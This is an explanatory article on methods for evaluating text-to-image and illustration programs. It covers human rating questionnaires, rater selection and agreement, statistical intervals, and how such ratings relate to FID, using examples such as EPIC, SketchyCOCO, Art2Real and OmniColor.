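In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) asked volunteers two questions about each pair of pictures, one about visual quality and one about fit to the text. EPIC is a program that checks a generated picture against the requirements in its prompt, then edits or replaces it if it fails. Twenty-five volunteers compared its pictures with those of four other methods on 200 prompts. The 800 pairs each got three ratings per question, for a total of 4,800 judgements. The volunteers didn't know which method had made which picture, and the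 side each picture appeared on was random. They were told to disregard the prompt when judging visual quality, and it appeared only beneath the question about fit to the text.

### Ratings and choices between pictures

Most papers in Otani and colleagues' survey used comparisons. Ten had people choose the best picture and nine had them rank several, while three used rating scales. Comparing is easier than rating, and people tend to be more consistent at it. But a program can win every comparison just because the other programs are terrible, and its win rate is not very informative once those programs are out of date. Because of these drawbacks, Otani and colleagues chose ratings.

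Ratings are less useful for comparing programs when nearly every picture gets the same one. In *Paint4Poem*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) had two GANs illustrate 75 classical Chinese poems in the style of the painter Feng Zikai. Five readers of classical Chinese rated each picture from 1 to 5 on three scales. The averages were 1.48 for pictorial quality, 1.55 for style and 1.28 for meaning. Both programs clearly did badly, and worst on meaning, but many pairs of pictures tied at the bottom of the scale, which makes it harder to tell which program was better.

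Including human-made illustrations among the pictures would have shown what a good score looks like, though for these poems that score might have been surprisingly low. Li and colleagues define a picture's meaning by whether it reflects the poem's images, such as the moon or a willow, but they found that 90% of Feng Zikai's paintings include less than a fifth of the images in their poems. A rater who followed the definition strictly would have given those paintings low scores for meaning.

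People choose consistently between pictures only when the pictures clearly differ. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people choosing the better match between picture and caption gave the same answer 95% of the time, partly because many of the pairs were very unequal. Roemmele and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.436 in the part of the study that mostly compared pictures made from scene descriptions with pictures made from raw story text, but 0.231 when every picture came from a language model's description.

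An overall comparison may also miss differences when a prompt has several requirements. On 199 of the prompts that EPIC's volunteers saw, EPIC scored 77.6 out of 100 in an automatic check of separate requirements, and the same generator without EPIC scored 65.3. Yet when asked which picture satisfied the whole prompt better, the volunteers preferred EPIC only 54.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The automatic check could be wrong, but a volunteer could also easily overlook one miscounted object. Separate questions, such as "Which animal is chasing the other?", make raters look at each requirement.

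### The wording of questions and answers

Otani and colleagues tested wording on 200 pairs of captions and images. Half of the images were real photographs and half were generated. Both versions of their questionnaire asked "How well does the image match the description?" and offered five answers. The answers between "Does not match at all" and "Matches exactly" were as follows.

| Point | General labels | Specific labels |
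|---|---|---|
| 2 | Matches just slightly | Has significant discrepancies |
| 3 | Matches somehow | Has several minor discrepancies |
| 4 | Matches almost exactly | Has a few minor discrepancies |

Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.26 with the specific labels. Raters can look for discrepancies and count them, whereas "somehow" means something different to each person. Agreement on visual quality rose from 0.18 to 0.39, but that question also changed, from the general quality of the image to whether it looked AI-generated or real. Even the improved figures are low, so a questionnaire with better labels still needs several raters.

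Wording can also push people towards an answer. To evaluate *RetAssist*, a program that illustrates stories for language learners, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked raters to agree or disagree with statements such as "The images are relevant to the story description". Some people tend to agree with any statement, and raters can tell from this one which answer the researchers hope for. "How much of the sentence does the picture show?" would be more neutral. The statement about visual quality, "The images are close to the real scene", is poorly suited to these illustrations because the program turned every picture into a cartoon.

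### Choosing and checking the raters

Many questionnaires rely on whoever is easy to reach. Chen and colleagues recruited five people from a local university for each of their two comparisons, and report most of the differences as significant at the 5% level. The test gives their statistic of 2.023 when all five raters lean the same way. Raters with no real preference would do so 2 × (½)⁵ = 6.25% of the time, so five raters are too few to reach the 5% level in an exact version of this test.

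Online platforms supply more participants, but they may not answer carefully. Otani and colleagues ran the same task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, using four ways of selecting workers, all of whom were adults.

| Workers admitted | Alpha, visual quality | Alpha, fit to the text | Median seconds per task | Average visual quality of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
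| Over 5,000 past tasks, at least 99% approved | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.81 |
| The same, living in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 | 2.83 |
| The same, after passing a short test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.71 |
| "Master" status from the platform | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 | 2.65 |

How raters were selected affected their agreement at least as much as the wording did. The least strictly selected group was also the fastest and rated the generated images about a point higher than the other groups did, so careless raters can bias a score as well as make it noisier. Otani and colleagues chose workers with Master status for their main study, although the platform doesn't explain how it awards that status.

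A researcher can also test raters on pictures where the answer is known. Roemmele and colleagues gave each participant three pairs in which one picture belonged to a different story, and excluded the six of 129 participants who failed any of them. Li and colleagues had their five readers match 20 poems to Feng Zikai's paintings. They got 90% to 100% right, which shows that they understood the poems, though five people can't represent readers in general.

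### How many pictures and how many ratings

Otani and colleagues estimated how many samples were needed by repeatedly drawing random subsets from their 1,000 captions and recalculating the scores. In their survey they state that a stable ranking of the competing programs needed more than 500 samples, but in their detailed analysis they write that the four programs needed more than 100 prompts. They don't explain the difference.

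The number of captions needed depends on how close the programs' ratings are. If the difference between two programs' ratings for the same caption has a standard deviation of one point, the 95% margin of error for the average difference over n captions is 1.96/√n, which is 0.20 points with 100 captions and 0.09 with 500. In Otani and colleagues' results, LAFITE and CogView2 were only 0.18 apart on fit to the text, so 100 captions would be too few to rank them, but 500 would be enough. Stable Diffusion was 0.62 ahead of LAFITE and 0.80 ahead of CogView2, and 100 captions are plenty for gaps of that size.

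Adding raters to a questionnaire doesn't make up for showing them too few pictures. Jeong, Kwon and Ye (2023), in *Zero-shot Generation of Coherent Storybook from Plain Text Story using Diffusion Models*, recruited 76 participants but showed them only four stories. The participants' answers give a precise result for those four stories but a very uncertain one for stories in general.

Suppose a researcher can collect 3,000 ratings of one program's pictures. Suppose also that the pictures' true quality has a variance of 1, as do different people's ratings of the same picture. If three people rate each of 1,000 pictures, the variance of the average score is 1/1,000 + 1/3,000, and the margin of error is 0.07. If 30 people rate each of 100 pictures, the variance is 1/100 + 1/3,000, and the margin is 0.20. Collecting many ratings per picture is worthwhile mainly when the researcher wants to judge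 individual pictures.

One rating per picture is still risky. Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings of each picture for 13 captions. When they used only a few of the 60, generated images sometimes scored higher than the real photographs on fit to the text. They suggest that researchers with small budgets rely only on differences of more than half a point.

### Measuring rater agreement

Krippendorff's alpha compares how much raters disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

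α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Suppose two people answer "Is the dog chasing the cat?" for 100 pictures and disagree about 20. If half of all their answers are yes, two answers picked at random would differ about half the time, so α = 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.60. If instead 90% of the answers are yes and they disagree about 16 pictures, two answers picked at random would differ only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, so α = 1 − 0.16/0.18 = 0.11. They agree more often than before, but alpha is much lower because nearly all the answers are yes, so it is worth reporting how often people gave each answer as well as alpha.

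For ratings from 1 to 5, one version of alpha squares the differences, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. *TextCanvasBench* (2026) reports an ordinal version, which uses only the order of the points and doesn't assume equal steps between them.

Alpha has a margin of error. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.39 for ratings of realism and artifacts on a 1-to-5 scale, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.50. Even with six raters, the result varied widely depending on who they were. According to the paper, an artifact occupies one part of a picture while the rating covers all of it, so one person may give a 4 to a good drawing with a mangled hand and another may give it a 2.

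Averaging several ratings of each picture increases reliability, which is the share of the variation in the averages that comes from real differences between the pictures. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard approximation, the average of k ratings has a reliability of kα/(1 + (k − 1)α). With an α of 0.26, the reliability is 0.51 for three ratings and 0.78 for ten.

Careful raters can also disagree. Otani and colleagues asked the same questions about two sets of prompts, using only workers with Master status. Alpha for fit to the text was 0.48 on ordinary captions but 0.19 on DrawBench, which has long and unusual prompts. With poems, readers may have good reasons to differ. One might want an illustration of Wang Changling's poem to show soldiers, and another might want an empty pass under the moon. If half of them rate a picture 1 and half rate it 5, the average is 3, a rating no reader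 gave. The researcher should then report the split, and can ask readers beforehand what they think the line means.

### From choices to strengths and intervals

The Bradley-Terry model turns choices between pairs into a strength for each program. If programs A and B have strengths a and b, the chance that people prefer A is:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

If A beats B in 60 of 80 comparisons, its win rate is 0.75, so their strengths are 3 to 1. The model is more useful with several programs. If B also has twice the strength of C, the strengths of A, B and C are 6, 2 and 1, and A should beat C in 6/7, or 86%, of comparisons. If people actually choose A over C only half the time, one strength per program isn't enough to describe their choices. Perhaps C has the better style, and raters weigh style more heavily when comparing A with C.

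A simple 95% interval for the win rate is:

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 80) = 0.75 ± 0.095

That is about 65% to 85%, or a strength ratio between 1.9 and 5.4. The calculation assumes 80 independent votes, but votes in a questionnaire are rarely independent.

Suppose the 80 votes come from four people who each judged the same 20 pairs. If B's picture in one pair is unusually bad, A probably gets all four votes on that pair, so they provide less information than votes on four different pairs would. With a correlation of 0.4 between votes on the same pair, 80 votes provide about as much information as 80/(1 + 3 × 0.4) = 36 independent votes, and the interval widens to 61% to 89%. If the four people always agreed, the interval would be 56% to 94%.

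Having the same people rate many pairs widens the interval in the same way. Someone who loves watercolour may vote for A 20 times because of its watercolours. Four people are also a very small sample of readers, however many pairs they judge.

A cluster bootstrap accounts for repeated pictures. The software draws prompts at random, with replacement, keeps all the votes for each drawn prompt together, and recalculates the win rate. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *TextCanvasBench* and Mun and colleagues both use intervals of this kind. The intervals for EPIC don't fully account for repeated raters, since each volunteer judged 96 pairs on average. A statistical model with separate terms for raters and prompts can account for repetition in both.

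Mun and colleagues found no significant difference between EPIC and any of the other methods. In the comparison with the unaided generator on fit to the text, the interval was 50.1% to 58.0%, which just excludes an even split. But they had tested four methods on each question, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. After a correction for this, the difference was no longer significant. They rightly add that this doesn't prove the methods are equal. With intervals of about four points on either side, the study could have missed a small advantage.

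The analysis also needs a rule for ties, and papers use different ones. Mun and colleagues count a tie as half a win, while Roemmele and colleagues count only outright wins. In one of Roemmele and colleagues' comparisons, the language model Claude 3.5 had a win rate of 49.6% against 39.7% for Llama 3.1. Counting ties as half-wins would raise Claude 3.5's win rate to 55%.

### When good looks affect judgements of meaning

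People who like a picture may rate it higher on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. This may have affected the ratings collected by Jeong and colleagues, whose program gives a story's main character the same face in every picture. They compared it with five other ways of editing the pictures, three of which repainted only a marked area and so left most of each scene unchanged. Yet participants rated how well the pictures matched the plot at 4.06 for the new program and 2.32 to 2.75 for these three. A spoiled face can hide an expression that matters to the plot, but that hardly seems enough to explain a gap of more than a point.

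The effect isn't inevitable, since the MUSIA annotators gave attractive pictures low ratings for relevance. Concrete questions, such as who is chasing whom, should reduce it because the answers don't depend on how well the picture is drawn. Researchers can also ask one group about looks and another about meaning. To measure the effect, they can slightly blur some pictures and show the original and blurred versions to separate groups. If the blurred versions get lower ratings for meaning, looks are influencing the answers.

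### A model questionnaire

The questions below cover both illustration tasks. Raters answer the first two after seeing only the picture. They then see examples of the intended style, and finally the sentence or the original photograph.

| What the rater sees | The dog and the cat | The mountain and the hut |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | How well made is this picture, whatever it shows? | How well made is this picture, whatever it shows? |
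| Picture only | In one sentence, what is happening? | In one sentence, what place is this? |
| Picture and four sample drawings | How closely does the way of drawing match the samples? | How closely does the way of drawing match the samples? |
| Picture and source: meaning | Which animals are there, and how many of each? Which is the larger kind of animal? Which is chasing the other? | Is anything important in the photograph missing? Has anything appeared that the photograph doesn't contain? |
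| Picture and source: composition | Does the edge cut off anything important? How easily can you see where the action is? | Is the hut in the same place? Is it the same size compared with the mountain? Does the drawing show more of the scene, less, or the same? |

Questions about facts need a "can't tell" option, and the one about the chase also needs "neither". The question about visual quality could use these five answers:

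1. Faults spoil the whole picture.
2. Faults spoil an important part.
3. There are several small faults.
4. There are one or two small faults.
5. I can see no faults.

The instructions should explain that exaggeration and flat colour are not faults in themselves. For a redrawn picture, they should also state whether the large heads an illustrator usually draws count as style or as a change of composition. For a poem or a figurative line, the researcher can replace the factual questions with two others. The rater answers "What does this line mean to you?" before seeing any picture, and "How well does the picture fit that meaning?" afterwards.

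Each rater should see the pictures in random order, without the programs' names, and should see only one picture per sentence or photograph. With a second picture, the rater would already know the sentence or photograph when answering the questions about the picture alone. A few control pictures help to show whether the questions work. A professional illustrator's drawing should score well on every question. A picture paired with the wrong sentence should fail on meaning, and a mirrored copy of a good redrawn mountain should fail only on the position of the hut.

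With 100 sentences, three programs and five raters per picture, the raters have to fill in the questionnaire 1,500 times. At a minute each, that takes 25 hours, or half an hour for each of 50 people. Before paying for it, the researcher should try the questions on a handful of people and rewrite any that they understand differently.

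## How are FID and questionnaire results combined?

The simplest way to combine FID with a questionnaire is to report both results and discuss them together, but many papers have only one of the two. *Hint-AUC* (Madono, Yuan and Simo-Serra, 2026) lists how 14 programs for colouring line drawings were evaluated. Seven were evaluated with FID and three with human judgements, but only one with both.

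### Selecting with FID, or giving each quality its own measure

Some researchers use FID to choose a program's settings, then ask people to judge the finished version. Koh, Baldridge and colleagues (2020) did this in *Text-to-Image Generation Grounded by Fine-Grained User Attention* with TReCS, a program that makes a picture from a spoken description and the mouse movements that accompany it. TReCS looks up photographs that match the description and uses the outlines of their objects. FID was 49.0 with one photograph, 48.7 with five and 60.5 with 100. The older Inception Score was also best with five, so the team chose five.

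Five people then compared each TReCS picture with one by AttnGAN. On one of the two test collections, AttnGAN had the better FID (56.6 against 61.9), but people found TReCS more realistic in 77.2% of comparisons. They also more often thought TReCS matched the description better (45.8% to 40.5%). Choosing between the two programs by FID on that collection would have meant discarding the one people preferred. It is safer to let people judge several shortlisted programs, including one with a slightly worse FID. Koh and colleagues regard automatic scores as useful feedback during development, but human evaluation as the better measure of quality.

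Other researchers measure each quality separately. Jamwal and Ramaneswaran (2023), in *Composite Diffusion*, rejected FID because it doesn't show whether a picture follows an artist's layout. They showed people the layout and text and asked them to rate content, layout, blending, technical quality and aesthetics separately. The general public rated their program best for blending, while artists and designers preferred a rival. *Story2Board* (2025) separates qualities more strictly, with five studies of illustrated stories that each covered one criterion.

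### Why an average of FID and ratings has no clear meaning

FID has no upper limit and lower is better, while a questionnaire rating usually runs from 1 to 5 and higher is better. To average them, a researcher has to decide how many FID points should count as much as one rating point, and neither measure provides a basis for that choice.

Suppose one program has an FID of 20 and an average rating of 3.0, and another has an FID of 30 and an average rating of 4.0. If an FID of 0 counts as 5 points and an FID of 100 as 1 point, the FIDs become 4.2 and 3.8. Averaging these with the ratings gives 3.6 and 3.9, so the second program wins. If an FID of 10 counts as 5 points and an FID of 30 as 1 point, the FIDs become 3.0 and 1.0. The combined scores are then 3.0 and 2.5, so the first program wins. Any such conversion from FID to points would also have to change whenever the reference set or the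 number of images changed.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Rethinking Floorplan Generation with Space Syntax* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced 15% of the pictures in six sets of generated floor plans. FID got worse in every set, but the plans' average size on the page moved closer to that of real plans. A combined score might have stayed the same.

### Two measures that leave out the meaning

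Özgen and Ekenel (2020), in *Words as Art Materials*, used FID and a survey to evaluate a program that turns about six keywords into a painting. One GAN makes a small picture from the keywords, and two more GANs enlarge and refine it without using the keywords again. FID was 384.67 after the first GAN, 234.18 after the second and 218.34 after the third. (Random noise scored 487.66.)

The whole improvement came from GANs that had no access to the keywords, so it isn't evidence that the pictures match the keywords better. Some of it may be due to picture size, since the first pictures are 64 pixels across and the last ones 256, and the FID software has to stretch the first ones much more to reach 299 pixels.

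In the survey, 186 people looked at 48 paintings, half of them by the program, and guessed whether a human or the program had made each one. They were right 73.8% of the time overall and 77.9% of the time for the program's paintings, which implies 69.7% for the human ones. They therefore mistook human paintings for the program's work more often (30.3%) than they mistook the program's paintings for human work (22.1%). The paper's conclusion gives 26.2% as the share of participants who were mistaken, but that figure is the share of answers that were wrong.

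Participants did not see the keywords. Shuffling the keywords among the finished paintings would have changed neither the FID nor the survey results. The printed examples are therefore the only evidence for Özgen and Ekenel's statement that the paintings are "fairly suited" to their descriptions. They could have tested this statement by asking people which of four keyword lists belonged to each painting.

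*Reviving Ancient Paintings via Poem* (2026), which uses poems to help colour old paintings, has a similar gap. Eight experts compared the results for 34 paintings by luminance, structure and colour, but the criteria did not include the poem's meaning.

### Asking which picture is most faithful to the original

In *Art2Real*, Tomei, Cornia and colleagues (2018) turned paintings into pictures that look like photographs, the opposite of what most illustration programs do. They computed FID against real photographs for six groups of paintings, including Monet's work, landscapes and portraits.

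The study also recruited 685 people to compare Art2Real with three rival methods. For one question, participants saw two versions of a painting and chose the more realistic one. For the other, they also saw the painting itself and chose the version more faithful to it. Each comparison used 650 pairs of pictures, and three people judged each pair.

| Program | Average FID | Chosen over Art2Real for realism | Chosen over Art2Real for faithfulness |
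|---|---|---|---|
| Art2Real | 56.81 | – | – |
| CycleGAN | 65.57 | 36.5% | 48.4% |
| UNIT | 72.12 | 27.9% | 25.5% |
| DRIT | 84.64 | 14.2% | 7.3% |

FID and the votes on realism rank the programs in the same order. Only the votes on faithfulness show that Art2Real had no clear advantage over CycleGAN in keeping to the painting. With 1,950 votes, the margin of error is at least 2.2 percentage points, so 48.4% is compatible with an even split. But the question doesn't separate meaning from composition, and some people may have judged faithfulness by colour.

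Tomei and colleagues also used FID to decide when to stop training Art2Real. They stopped if FID had not improved for 30 epochs, but trained CycleGAN and UNIT for the number of epochs their developers recommended. This may have given Art2Real a small advantage on FID, so the votes are the more independent evidence. For portraits, CycleGAN had a better FID than Art2Real (30.60 against 34.03). The paper gives only overall percentages for the votes, so readers can't check whether people also preferred CycleGAN's portraits.

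### Rating the layout separately

In *Controllable Multi-domain Semantic Artwork Synthesis*, Huang, Iizuka and colleagues (2023) tested programs that paint a landscape from a map showing where the sky, water, mountains and so on should be. Their own program, CMSAS, paints in four styles: ink wash, Monet, Van Gogh and watercolour. They used FID to compare the generated pictures with real artworks.

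Fifteen participants each made 500 choices between two pictures, judging realism and style together. They then rated from 0 to 3 how well each picture matched the map shown beside it.

| Program | FID, all styles | Chosen over CMSAS | Layout rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMSAS | 55.03 | – | 2.68 |
| Co-Mod GAN | 67.38 | 30.85% | 2.51 |
| OASIS | 78.04 | 32.29% | 2.61 |
| SEAN | 89.52 | 34.74% | 2.55 |
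| SMIS | 97.38 | 20.39% | 2.32 |

All three measures put CMSAS first and SMIS last, but they rank the programs in between differently. Co-Mod GAN has the second-best FID but the second-worst layout rating. A developer choosing among CMSAS's four rivals for layout would do better with OASIS.

The gaps are small, though. CMSAS leads OASIS by only 0.07 points on layout, and the paper doesn't state how many ratings each average is based on. If each pairing of programs appeared equally often, the margin of error for the votes is about four points, so the order of Co-Mod GAN, OASIS and SEAN is uncertain. The layout rating also combines meaning and composition, because a missing lake and a misplaced one both conflict with the map.

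Huang and colleagues used only FID to test the parts of their program. Adding the parts improved FID from 78.83 to 49.33 for ink-wash paintings, with smaller gains for the other styles. Nobody rated the layout of the intermediate versions, so we don't know which parts help a picture follow its map.

### When FID and people disagree about realism

*SketchyCOCO* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that turns a rough sketch of a scene into a realistic picture. It creates the foreground objects, such as zebras or giraffes, and then fills in the background. For each of 37 scenes, thirty participants picked the most realistic of five pictures, then rated from 1 to 4 how similar each picture was to the real photograph the sketch was based on.

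| Program and input | FID, whole picture | FID, foreground | Chosen as most realistic | Similarity to the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauGAN, labelled map | 80.3 | 123.0 | 20.8% | 2.894 |
| Ashual and Wolf, object layout | 123.1 | 183.6 | 8.3% | 1.874 |
| SketchyCOCO, sketch | 164.8 | 112.0 | 59.1% | 2.168 |
| Ashual and Wolf, list of relations | 167.7 | 181.9 | 11.8% | 1.570 |
| GauGAN, labelled sketch | 215.1 | 239.5 | 0.0% | 1.210 |

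The new program easily won the vote on realism, although its FID was twice that of GauGAN with a labelled map. The researchers suggest that participants cared more about the foreground than the background. The table supports this, because FID computed only on the foreground ranks all five entries in the same order as the vote.

The researchers also point out that GauGAN could draw every category of thing in the photographs, while their own program was limited to 17. Their program's scenes therefore lacked some of what the photographs contained, which can raise FID even if everything in the picture looks real. This may be why FID for the whole picture agrees better with the similarity ratings (a rank correlation of 0.9) than with the votes on realism (0.5), though five entries are too few to be sure.

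The similarity question isn't a fair test of whether a program follows a sketch, because participants compared the pictures with a photograph. GauGAN's map came directly from that photograph, so it was more accurate than the sketch.

In the same paper's test on single objects, Gao and colleagues asked a better question. They showed participants a generated picture and six sketches of the same kind of object, and asked which sketch the picture came from. The new program had the best FID (87.6) and won 63.7% of the votes on realism, but people identified the right sketch only 57.6% of the time. One version of SketchyGAN, a rival program, had an FID of 141.5 and won 9.3% of the votes on realism, yet people identified its sketch 94.5% of the time. Gao and colleagues explain that its pictures look like coloured-in sketches with almost the same outlines. An illustrator who wanted to keep the pose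 would have good reason to choose this version, despite its worse FID and fewer votes on realism.

### A recent study of colouring animation

In *OmniColor*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) combined automatic scores with three separate questions for human participants. They tested OmniColor, which colours line drawings, on 900 frames from six animated series outside its training data. Each program in the comparison received a line drawing and a written description. Ten participants reviewed the whole test set and chose the best of four results for structure, following the instructions and visual quality.

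| Program | FID | SSIM | Structure | Instructions | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniColor | 84.86 | 0.757 | 81.0% | 42.1% | 59.9% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 148.49 | 0.525 | 9.3% | 12.5% | 13.1% |
| Nano Banana | 153.08 | 0.528 | 7.6% | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 179.87 | 0.607 | 2.1% | 17.6% | 11.8% |

OmniColor ranks first on every measure, but its lead is much smaller for following instructions than for structure. Qwen-Image-Edit has the second-best FID but the fewest votes for following instructions. Seedream 4.5 has the second-best SSIM against the original frames, but people chose it least often for structure.

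The percentages show only how often each program came first. Qwen-Image-Edit could have been a close second in most cases and still received few votes. Zhang and colleagues also report an "overall preference" of 61.0% for OmniColor, which equals the average of its three percentages. This average is easier to interpret than one that includes FID, because all three figures are shares of votes. But it gives structure and instructions equal weight, and a studio might care more about one than the other.

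### An invented example with two systems

The figures in this example are invented. A publisher has systems A and B redraw the same 5,000 photographs in an illustrator's style. The reference set for FID is 470 of the illustrator's published drawings. For 200 of the photographs, five raters compare each system's version with the original, and the majority answer counts.

| Result | System A | System B |
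|---|---|---|
| FID | 62 | 75 |
| Shows the same things as the photograph | 58% | 81% |
| Everything is in the same place | 49% | 77% |
| Average visual quality, 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

System A has the better FID, but system B keeps the meaning and composition of more photographs. The publisher should look for other explanations before accepting both results.

The reference set might favour A. If most of the 470 drawings contain children, and A tends to add children to empty landscapes, the added children could both improve its FID and lower its ratings for meaning. The publisher can check by counting the children in both systems' pictures.

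The number of images is an unlikely explanation, because both systems produced 5,000. The publisher can check by computing FID on several random halves of the images to see whether A always scores better. The gap of 23 percentage points in the ratings for meaning has a margin of error of about nine points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The wording of the questions could also have affected A's score. If the illustrator always draws large heads and raters counted these as changes of position, A might have lost points for imitating the style well. The publisher can look at the pictures that failed and see why.

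If the results hold up, the publisher can conclude that B keeps the content of these photographs better, and that A's pictures as a set are statistically closer to the illustrator's drawings. A's better FID doesn't show that A draws better, and the ratings for visual quality are nearly equal. B is the better choice for a guidebook in which readers must recognise the places.

With different figures, A could have had any of four combinations of results.

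| A's FID compared with B's | A's ratings for meaning and composition | What to check | Conclusion if the result holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Whether both sets have the same size and file format, and whether attractive pictures got higher ratings for meaning | A is the better choice for sources like these |
| Better | Worse | Whether A adds subjects that are common in the reference set, and whether raters counted the style as an error | A is closer to the reference set, and B keeps the sources better |
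| Worse | Better | Whether the reference set lacks the subjects in the sources, whether there were too few images, and whether the questions really covered meaning and composition | A keeps the sources better, but its pictures differ more from the reference set |
| Worse | Worse | Whether A's files were resized or compressed differently, and whether raters understood the questions | B is the better choice, though the cause is still unknown |

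When FID is worse but the ratings are better, colour is also worth checking. *Language-based Image Colorization* (2025) reports that changing only the colour saturation of real images gave them a different FID from the originals. If A uses stronger colours than the illustrator, the publisher can reduce the saturation and compute FID again. A large improvement would mean that much of the difference was in colour, which is easy to correct.

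### What a report needs to state

Test conditions can determine which program people prefer. Madono and colleagues compared their colouring program, DetFill, with an older one, Diffusart, in a study with 32 participants and 6,144 judgements. People preferred DetFill in 19.5% of comparisons when the programs received no colour hints, but in 91.4% when they received a hint for every region. Reporting either figure without the number of hints would mislead readers.

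A reader can check a combined evaluation if the report states the following.

- **The sources:** which sentences or pictures the programs received, how the researchers chose them, and any extra information such as colour hints. The report should also state whether FID and the questionnaire used the same generated pictures, and whether anyone picked the best of several attempts.
- **The FID calculation:** the feature extractor, the software, the method of resizing, the file format and the number of generated images.
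- **The reference set:** which images it contains, how many there are, and how closely their subjects match the sources.
- **Any selection by FID:** which settings or stopping points the researchers chose with it, and whether they used the same reference set for the final score.
- **The questionnaire:** the exact questions and answer options, who the raters were, and whether they saw the sentence, the original picture or examples of the style.
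- **The ratings:** how many pictures people judged, how many ratings each picture received, and how well the raters agreed. *Audit & Repair* (2025), for example, gives a separate kappa for each of six story-illustration programs, ranging from 0.67 to 0.74.
- **The results:** a separate figure and margin of error for each quality, the treatment of ties, and every comparison the researchers made, including those their own program lost.
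- **The decision rule:** which quality mattered most for the intended use, and whether the researchers decided this before they saw the results.
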